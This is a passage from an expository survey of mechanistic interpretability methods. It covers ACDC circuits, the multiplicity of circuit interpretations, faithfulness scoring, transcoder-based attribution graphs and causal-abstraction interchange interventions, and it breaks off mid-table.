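An edge in a circuit therefore has the same meaning as an edge in the computation graph, except that we also know ablating it changed the score by more than the threshold. A label like "name-mover head" comes from further experiments on what the head attends to and what it adds to the residual stream. Conmy and colleagues treat this interpretation as a later step, which ACDC doesn't attempt. To turn a circuit into the simpler kind of causal model, a researcher still has to specify which variables its activations represent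 and what function each node computes. A circuit isn't a reasoning graph either, because its edges carry numbers and don't connect claims.

### Counting the circuits in small networks

A network can contain many circuits for the same task, though researchers often write about "the" circuit. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subgraph of their small XOR network as a network of its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

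They then interpreted the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates. Working layer by layer, they looked for gates whose values were consistent with a neuron's activations, given the gates already assigned to its parents. The average circuit had 535.8 complete interpretations, or 45,543 in total, not counting versions that only swapped the labels 0 and 1. These can be real alternatives with different intermediate gates. For example, one can build XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse".

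As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

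These counts partly reflect how easy the task is. XOR on two bits has only four cases, which rule out few interpretations, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only by an edge or two. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring smaller, sparser circuits didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one should reject an explanation just because it has one more node than a completely different one.

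### Several circuits, one mechanism?

Suppose two heads both pass the name "Mary" to the output, and either would be enough. ACDC removes whichever head it examines first, because the other is sufficient, and then has to keep the other. If it examines them in the opposite order, it returns a different circuit. The network's computation is the same in both cases, so the difference between the circuits comes from the search.

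Evidence for this reply in a particular case should show that each circuit works on the inputs that produced the other, that edges found in only one circuit help about equally on both sets of inputs, and that swapping internal states between the two sets still leads to the right answers. The same tests should also detect a difference when the mechanisms do differ, since otherwise passing them is only weak evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

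Bayat Makou and colleagues ran tests of all these kinds. Their main task is pure copying, in which the prompt has five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training text and added a mixed set as a control. Three fresh samples per condition for each of five models gave 75 circuits.

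In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap is small but statistically reliable, so one could take it as evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

The other tests suggest the opposite. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the core of edges common to all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by about 76 percentage points on the band those edges came from and 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. In the four larger models, replacing the internal state with one from another band produced that other band's target at least 94% of the time. The team also trained small transformers on a task with two different rules, copying from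 the prompt and giving a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the method detected the difference.

Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three samples, but the circuits performed almost equally well on one another's test data. This is hard to explain if each circuit is a separate mechanism.

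The circuits aren't fully interchangeable as they stand. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. That seems plausible, because the pattern didn't appear in their second task, subject–verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits weren't systematically larger. Their tests can't detect differences at the level of token positions or of features inside a component.

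The reply works fairly well for different circuits from different inputs, but not for the 535.8 interpretations of a single circuit, because those are rival accounts of what the same neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic response that uniqueness may not matter if the explanation only has to predict or control the network. Any of the interpretations might then be adequate for the inputs they tested, though two that match on those inputs could still differ on new ones.

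### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers usually choose among the many candidate circuits by measuring faithfulness, which requires running each circuit with everything outside it ablated. The remaining components then receive inputs they wouldn't get in a normal run, which Geng and colleagues call context distortion. A circuit could score well because it handles these unusual inputs rather than because it does what the model normally does.

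Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, based on the KL divergence from the full model's output. They also measured how often the circuit's answer matched the full model's on 100 new prompts or, for the task about years, how often the year ending it gave was high enough. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better score does worse on the new prompts.

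To test the score separately from the search, they first made candidate circuits by hand, swapping some components of a known circuit for others. On four language-model tasks, the score misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of these candidates when the replacement values came from other prompts. The rate depended heavily on the ablation. On the task about years, it was 4.4% with values from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros. They also tested ten small networks built to perform known computations. On one of these, with zero ablation, the score ranked an altered circuit above the true one in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the true one, on average.

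They then compared the outputs of four automated methods on the language-model tasks. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of every edge from gradients, which is much faster than testing edges one by one, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep by optimisation. With values from other prompts, the results for pairs from the same method were:

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in a misranked pair |
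|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The losses are small, so many of these mistakes involve circuits of nearly equal quality. Some reversals would happen even without context distortion, because the two measures differ. A circuit's probabilities can be closer overall to the full model's while its top answer is wrong. The zero-ablation results are more worrying because their losses can be very large.

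To test whether context distortion contributes, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals that the ablation had replaced. They tried up to fifty random selections of signals per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough to correct it.

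This is decent evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that context distortion was the main cause, since fifty attempts give many chances to flip a close comparison. One could check this by measuring how often the same search flips a pair that the score had ranked correctly. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute on its own.

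Their criterion for the "better" circuit is also limited, because it measures only whether the circuit's answers match the model's when the rest of the network is ablated. They acknowledge that a circuit can match every answer without being the mechanism the model uses. The study therefore shows that a standard score can favour circuits that reproduce behaviour less well, but it doesn't identify the true circuit in a language model.

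### Comparing two networks without describing either

If edges are a poor guide to whether two mechanisms are the same, we need another criterion. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, two networks can share an interpretation even if nobody has written it down.

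Nobody can list every such network, so the paper approximates. It takes two networks, A and B, and makes variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. It then checks whether A's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of B, after allowing for linear transformations, and does the same for B. If s is the number of times that a network is closer to its own variant in n rounds, with two comparisons per round, the score is

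1 − |s/n − 1|

A score of 1 means each network is as likely to be closer to the other network as to its own variant, while a score of 0 means the comparison always distinguishes the two networks.

This could distinguish between networks that give identical answers. For example, it could tell a parity network that runs the tree from one that runs the chain, because no transformation of the tree's p and q recovers the chain's r3.

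The paper tested the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It used six hand-written algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, with 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the counting algorithms. This is strong evidence that the method works when the algorithms are known, particularly because the variants had different architectures and weights.

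On the "Mary and John" task, the average similarity score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. But models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations similar even if they use different algorithms. Two Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and the paper offers only a tentative explanation.

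The method also needs a circuit to start from, because researchers use the circuit to decide which components are safe to alter. If the circuit leaves out something important, some of the variants will no longer run the original algorithm, and the method will compare the wrong networks.

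## Attribution graphs as graphs of a substitute model

The nodes of an attribution graph are features instead of heads and MLPs, and researchers can give many of them a readable label, such as "the word Digital". The drawback is that these features belong to a second network, which researchers train to imitate parts of the first. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes the best-known version of this method and applies it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

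### Training the substitute

The main obstacle to tracing features is the MLP. Because it is nonlinear, an early feature's influence on a later one depends on everything else that enters the MLP at the same time. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input through a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It models a step of computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder models only what the activations contain. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with sparse autoencoders.

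Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

and the predicted MLP output is

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^{1→ℓ} a^1 + … + W_dec^{ℓ→ℓ} a^ℓ

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and the true output y^ℓ, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

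The next step is to replace every MLP output with its prediction and run the network, computing attention as usual. This replacement model gave the same top next token as the 18-layer original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, since later features receive inputs that earlier predictions have distorted. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on its own prompts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

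### Fitting it to one prompt

A substitute that matches only half of the original model's answers is not accurate enough to stand in for it, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, then freeze the attention weights and the numbers that rescale the residual stream at their values from that run. At every layer and position, they also add an error term, y − ŷ, to make up for whatever the transcoder missed.

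After this, only multiplication by constants and addition lie between one feature and the next. The weight of an edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, without going through another feature. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

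One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Here is a much smaller version of such a graph, with invented numbers. It has three features, "Digital", "Analytics" and "say DAG", and one error node. The first two features have activations of 2 and 4 and get all their input from their own words in the prompt.

| Edge | Calculation | Weight |
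|---|---|---|
| "Digital" → "say DAG" | 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
| "Analytics" → "say DAG" | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| error → "say DAG" | fixed | 1 |
| "say DAG" → score of DAG | 6 × 0.5 | 3 |
| "Digital" → score of DAG | 2 × 0.25 | 0.5 |
| error → score of DAG | fixed | 0.5 |

The inputs to "say DAG" add up to 6, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 6. The inputs to the score add up to 4.

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so the last step is pruning. To measure a node's influence, one first divides the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same node. The influence along a path is the product of these shares, and a node's total influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. If N is the matrix of shares, these totals are entries of N + N² + N³ + …, with one term for each path length. In the example, "say DAG"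 has an influence of 3/4 = 0.75. "Digital" has 0.125 directly and 0.375 through "say DAG", or 0.5 in total. "Analytics" has 0.25, so it would be the first feature pruned, even though the acronym needs the A from "Analytics".

With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. On another acronym prompt, pruning left 55 nodes.

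### Why an exact match proves little

The local replacement model's activations and outputs exactly match the original model's on the prompt it was built for, because error terms add back whatever the transcoders miss. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4, the error term is 1. If the transcoder predicts 0, the error term is 5, and the total is still correct. The match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is any good. The error terms are also specific to one input, which is why, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the two models behave identically only on that input.

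Even a transcoder with no error at all could get its answers in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the substitute responds to interventions as the original does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple case where the two come apart. The original computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately, using

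|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random lists learns this solution. But when the list (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) makes up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learns a feature that detects this whole list and outputs all three ones. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of three.

Both methods give the right answer on the repeated list, but they can differ when an input changes. Suppose a feature of this kind computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and adds the result to the first three outputs. If x1 is lowered from 1 to 0.5, the original returns 0.5, 1, 1, while this feature alone returns 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, because the substitute has memorised something that the original did not.

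Olah tested a possible repair that penalises the transcoder when small changes to the input affect it differently from the MLP. It removed the memorised feature in this example but slightly distorted some others, and he describes the work as very preliminary. He also points out that a transcoder can stray only so far, because it has to match the original after every layer, not just at the end. Still, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph is first an explanation of the substitute. It explains the original only if the substitute is faithful.

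### Testing the graph against the original

The most direct test is to change something in the original model and check whether the graph predicted the result. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

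That is a good result, but part of it is nearly automatic. The experiments keep attention frozen, so the edge weight and the experiment both depend on the same vectors and frozen constants, and a direct edge from A to B will almost certainly pass. Ameisen and colleagues say that the real test is a chain. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A automatically lowers B, and the test is whether C falls too.

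They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The response's direction became less accurate gradually, but its size could be badly wrong, especially for larger transcoders. They suspect that freezing the rescaling of the residual stream causes this. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about short steps than about effects many layers later.

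In their case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features at once and found the effects they expected on the original model's output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this check is partly independent of the substitute, because a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear. The check is also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its value to change the answer.

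Two other scores measure how much of the graph comes from features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt's tokens. In the small example, an error node supplies 0.25 of the influence, so the replacement score is 0.75. The completeness score gives partial credit by checking each node's direct inputs and weighting the nodes by influence, which gives 0.90 for the same graph. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, whose features contribute only to their own layer:

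| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

A high replacement score doesn't show mechanistic faithfulness. The memorising feature in Olah's example reproduces the repeated list without error and would score perfectly there. The score can also rise for other reasons. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs and found that the one with the worst reconstruction error had the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to the design having more active features per token (452, compared with 360 for two of the other designs), and so more paths through features.

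### Shorter paths and missing steps

The path lengths in the table come from graphs of the same network. On average, influence travels from the prompt to the answer in 2.3 steps with one substitute and 3.7 with the other, so we can't tell from the graph how many steps the original network's computation takes.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph collapsed these into features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, and it may be a fair simplification if the later layers only keep amplifying the same signal. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph did not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoder "has a different causal structure than the underlying model". They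 say the cross-layer graph is mechanistically unfaithful if these features also reinforce each other in the original model.

The training penalty may encourage such shortcuts. For each layer, it is

λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

where ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of a single vector that joins feature i's contributions to all layers. A feature that contributes one unit to each of four layers has a vector of length √4 = 2. Four separate features that contribute one unit each have a combined length of 4, and the tanh widens the gap because it flattens out for large values. It is therefore cheaper for an early feature to supply later results directly than for a new feature to compute them when they are needed.

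Suppose one MLP in the parity network computes p and q, and a second MLP combines them into the answer. A cross-layer transcoder could learn sixteen features, one for each possible input, with only one active at a time. Each feature would add the right p and q to the first MLP's output and the right answer to the second's. The substitute's predictions would all be correct, and its graph would go from the bits to the answer in one step. But flipping p would change the original network's answer and not the substitute's.

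*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of rewriting in a small Boolean network whose true computation was known. It also gives preliminary evidence that the two types of transcoder sometimes lead to very different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models. Nobody knows the true computation in those cases, so the difference doesn't show which type is wrong. In the perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the two types did about equally well on direction. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors after one layer, but in the largest ones errors then built up slightly faster.

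The choice of nodes also depends on the substitute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single MLP neurons. In the late layers of four Gemma models, these copies made up 58–83% of all feature activations. The paper also compared transcoders trained twice from different random starting points. In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 features had a close match in the other run, and about 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. The remaining features varied more between runs and responded to small changes differently from the MLP. Many still represented readable concepts, so a clear label is weak evidence that the original model uses a feature.

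### What the graph leaves out

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answered B, and in the graph this was mainly due to an active feature for text following "(b)". That explains how the letter B reached the output, but not why Haiku selected 1945. The selection depends on which option the heads attend to, and this is a constant in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues report that this makes the graph "essentially useless" for many prompts.

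Error nodes hide other parts of the computation. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing a path backward stops when it reaches one. In one test, Haiku refused a request for a password-stealing macro written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which made it impossible to trace where the refusal features came from. A poor prediction is unsurprising here because the prompt looks very unlike the transcoder's training text, but unusual prompts are often the ones people most want to explain.

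The graph also shows only active features, though a feature's inactivity can matter just as much. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what kept the "can't answer" features inactive, but they aren't in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works when researchers already suspect what to compare; otherwise they have tens of millions of inactive features to search.

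### Adding attention to the graph

A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to explain attention. Before rescaling, the attention score between two positions is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the attending and the attended position, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each stream is approximately a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums turns the score into a list of terms, one for every pair of features, plus terms for a constant and for what the features miss. Three features at one position and four at the other give twelve feature pairs. The largest terms are the attention attributions that explain the score.

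They also calculate how much each head contributes to every edge. Because information can pass between distant layers through a huge number of chains of heads, they put sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. These autoencoders replace the transcoders, so influence through the MLPs is no longer linear. The new graph explains attention better, but its edges through MLPs may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

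On the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to the tokens of option B because "correct answer" features were active there. Moving these features to other options changed Haiku's answer, which is good evidence that they matter. But Kamath and colleagues could not determine how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct answer, because error nodes again hid the inputs.

When asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, Haiku answered yes. Some heads responded when the stated colour and the fruit fitted together, and others when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer to no. The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with "yellow", as a person might when writing out the steps, but they found no clear evidence of this.

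The method still explains attention scores instead of attention weights. The weights across all positions must add up to one, so explaining why a head attended to one word may require explaining why it gave little weight to the others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative effects that lower the other words' scores, but they have to look for the important ones by hand.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further until its heads use far fewer connections. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. The resulting graph is simpler, but it describes the retrained model, so it is again unclear whether the original works the same way.

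### Tracing the original neurons

Because the substitute causes so many problems, one alternative is to use the original model's own neurons as nodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found neurons worse than transcoders on every measure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got much better results with a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's importance. They also used the values inside the MLP, before its second matrix mixes them together, which made circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLP's output.

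They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that need a singular or plural verb. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. They ran these tests on the original model without replacing its MLPs, so there are no error nodes. Their method still treats attention weights and other nonlinear steps as constants when it estimates importance. The task is also simple, with only four sentence patterns.

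Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained one linear correction to the result. This matched the original model's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, but it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reproduces therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour. However, neurons are harder to label. For common two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the same was almost never true of neurons.

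### Labelling graphs automatically

Even a pruned graph takes a long time to interpret, partly because several features often share one role. Researchers usually group such features by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates this for graphs of neurons. For each neuron, it records how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. It then groups neurons with similar records. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the records from the description alone.

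The automatic labels were tested on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for which people had already labelled the groups. Automatic and human labels predicted which words activate a group about equally well, with average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779 respectively. The automatic labels were better at predicting a group's effects on the answer, with an average correlation of 0.812 compared with 0.648.

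A label can predict these records well and still be wrong about the original model, because the records rely on the same linear approximation as the graph. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) therefore test labels by intervention. They label a cross-layer transcoder's features by how the features respond to several related prompts. They then suppress the features for one item, such as Dallas, Texas and Austin, amplify those for another, and check whether Gemma 2 2B gives the second item's answer. This test is harder than the frozen-attention experiments because they let attention change in response to the intervention.

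The swap worked for 72.8% of pairs of US states, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. When the question asked for a painter's first name, it worked for only 18.9% of pairs, compared with 1.1% for random features. All four rates count the best result from several combinations of features and, where the default strength failed, from a search over other strengths. The labels therefore capture something real about the original model, at least for simple facts. The swaps are weaker evidence for the arrows, because most successful swaps between states changed only some of the three groups of features for city, state and capital. If amplifying the features for the capital is enough to produce its name, a successful swap doesn't show that the model normally finds the capital through the state.

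## Causal models tested by swapping internal states

Swaps like the ones between US states are more informative if researchers first write down a causal model that predicts the result of every swap, including those that should make no difference. The theory behind such tests, causal abstraction, compares a low-level model (the network) with a high-level one (the proposed causal model).

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum somewhere, and then adds the third. To test this, an experimenter runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, which normally give 6 and 15, and copies the activations at the suspected location from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the first run should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.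 This procedure is called an interchange intervention. The input that receives the activations is the base, and the input that supplies them is the source.

### Intervening and translating

A test like this needs an alignment map, the rule saying which activations stand for which variable of the causal model. The full rule has two parts. One part, τ, translates states of the network into states of the causal model, and the other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the causal model. Geiger, Harding and Icard state the central requirement as

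τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the causal model, and i is any intervention from a permitted set. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first, carry it out on the causal model, and run that. The two have to agree for every permitted intervention. Doing nothing counts as an intervention too, so the ordinary answers also have to match.

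The causal model can have far fewer arrows than the network. In the addition example, the place that stores the first sum may also receive input from the third number. The hypothesis only requires that the third number doesn't affect what that place contributes.

Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers sample pairs of inputs. Suppose the alignment map puts variable X at location L. Let N_{L←s}(b) be the network's answer on base b when L has its value from source s, and let H_{X←s}(b) be the causal model's answer after the matching swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested pairs for which the two answers agree:

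IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) with N_{L←s}(b) = H_{X←s}(b)) / (number of pairs tested)

On a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score about 50%.

### Swapping states in the parity network

Swaps can separate the parity network's two rival causal models, the tree and the chain. Take 1011 as the base and 1000 as the source:

| | Base 1011 | Source 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state (p, q) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
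| r2, parity of the first two bits | 1 | 1 |
| r3, parity of the first three bits | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |

In the chain, the output is r3 XOR x4. If we replace the base's r3 with the source's, the output should change from 1 to 1 XOR 1 = 0. But both inputs put the network in the same hidden state, so copying all or part of that state from one run to the other leaves the output at 1. A more complex alignment map can't help, because it would still map the two identical states to the same values.

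The chain does no better on other pairs. Its prediction depends on the source's x3 and the base's x4, but the hidden layer doesn't encode either value separately. For any two hidden states, the chain predicts 1 for exactly half of the input pairs that produce them, so every alignment map for r3 scores 50% over the 256 ordered pairs.

For the tree, the base is still 1011, and the source is 0010, which has p = 0, q = 1 and an output of 1. Giving the base the source's p should produce 0 XOR 0 = 0. The network's hidden state becomes (0, 0), and its output is 0. Both inputs normally give 1, so this answer can't have come from either run alone. The tree passes on all 256 pairs, for both p and q.

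Causal scrubbing, a related method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations and checking whether the network still performs as well. It replaces an activation with its value on another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. For example, 1011 and 0100 both have p = 1, so copying p from one to the other shouldn't affect the output. It also replaces everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from unrelated inputs, and performance should drop if the hypothesis leaves out something that matters. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis as applications of the same theory.

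### Learning the alignment map

The parity network stores p and q in separate places, but trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Suppose two neurons hold a + b and a − b, and the causal model has a variable for a. The neurons' values are (3, −1) in the base, where a = 1 and b = 2, and (4, 4) in the source, where a = 4 and b = 0. Giving the base the source's a should produce (6, 2), but copying whole neurons can only produce (4, −1), (3, 4) or (4, 4). The swap works if we first rotate the two-dimensional space by 45 degrees, so that one axis measures a and the other measures b, and then swap only the value along the a axis.

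Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. As Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, it works on the activations at one place in the network:

1. Multiply the base's and the source's activations by a rotation matrix R.
2. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
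4. Adjust R to make the causal model's answer more probable.

Training changes only R and leaves the network's parameters fixed. It minimises the sum of −log P(y) over many pairs, where y is the causal model's answer after the swap and P is the network's output probability after its own swap. The researcher then measures the accuracy on pairs not used in training.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a task of saying whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether both pairs match. A natural causal model compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results, like the tree of XNOR gates. Researchers could not find this tree in a trained network by assigning sets of neurons to its variables, but they found it after rotating the activations.

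### An early test on pairs of sentences

Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried interchange interventions on a language task with a known tree-shaped solution. Each example has two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and the network must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. An algorithm produced the correct labels by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, then the whole sentences. After further training, the language model BERT labeled 88.5% of hard test examples correctly, while a simpler recurrent network reached 46.3%.

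They tested one variable of this tree at a time, such as the relation between the two object phrases. For example, "odd idea" is narrower than "idea". At each place they considered, they made swaps for all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair passed in both directions.

For the object phrases, the best place was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object phrase. The largest set there had 383 examples. In the recurrent network, no variable had a set of more than 25.

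The gap between the networks is large, so BERT probably uses something like this relation on part of the data. However, a set needed only one pair for which the swap changed the causal model's answer. In many of the other pairs, the correct answer could stay the same after the swap, so a swap with no effect on BERT would pass. The result also does little to identify the exact variable. When Geiger, Lu and colleagues let the variable also depend on the first sentence's subject noun, the largest set still had 372 examples.

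They also trained probes, small models that predict a property from activations. The probes could recover the relation between the object phrases at nearly every place, but swaps had the effect the causal model predicted at only a few.

### Finding a statement by its position

Li, Tan and colleagues tested a causal model of how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, answers questions about a list of statements. Each prompt contains ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The causal model has one internal variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. Under this hypothesis, Gemma first works out the position and then looks up the answer there.

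Gemma answered over 98% of the questions correctly, and the researchers swapped activations only between prompts it got right. They copied the entire layer-15 activation at the last token from one prompt (the source) into another (the base). If the source asks about the ninth statement and the base asks about the second, then under the hypothesis Gemma should answer from the base's ninth statement.

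Only 24% of the prompt pairs passed in both directions. The hypothesis worked well when the question was about the first three statements or the last one, and poorly for the six in between. On new prompts about the four positions where it worked well, the interchange intervention accuracy was 90%. A classifier that used the model's internal features to choose suitable prompts raised this to 98%.

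These results are good evidence that Gemma uses a position variable near the ends of the list. A swap from the second statement to the tenth changes the predicted answer, so the test would fail if the swap had no effect on Gemma's answer. The results are also evidence against the hypothesis as a general account, because Gemma answers questions about the middle statements correctly too and must use something else there.

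### From a high score to an implementation

Suppose an auditor finds a causal model with an accuracy close to 100%. A tempting argument runs as follows:

1. The causal model correctly predicts the results of nearly all swaps.
2. So changing the aligned activations has the same effects as changing the variable.
3. So the network computes this variable and uses it to get its answers.

The third step doesn't follow, because the alignment map may perform part of the computation itself. For example, suppose the parity network's hidden layer also contains c, a copy of x3 that the output ignores. The network computes p XOR q with or without c.

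But we can now define r3 as p XOR c, and we can recover x4 as q XOR c. Together with c, these values determine p and q, so the recoding loses no information. Here is the swap that the chain failed before:

| | p | q | c | r3 = p XOR c | x4 = q XOR c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
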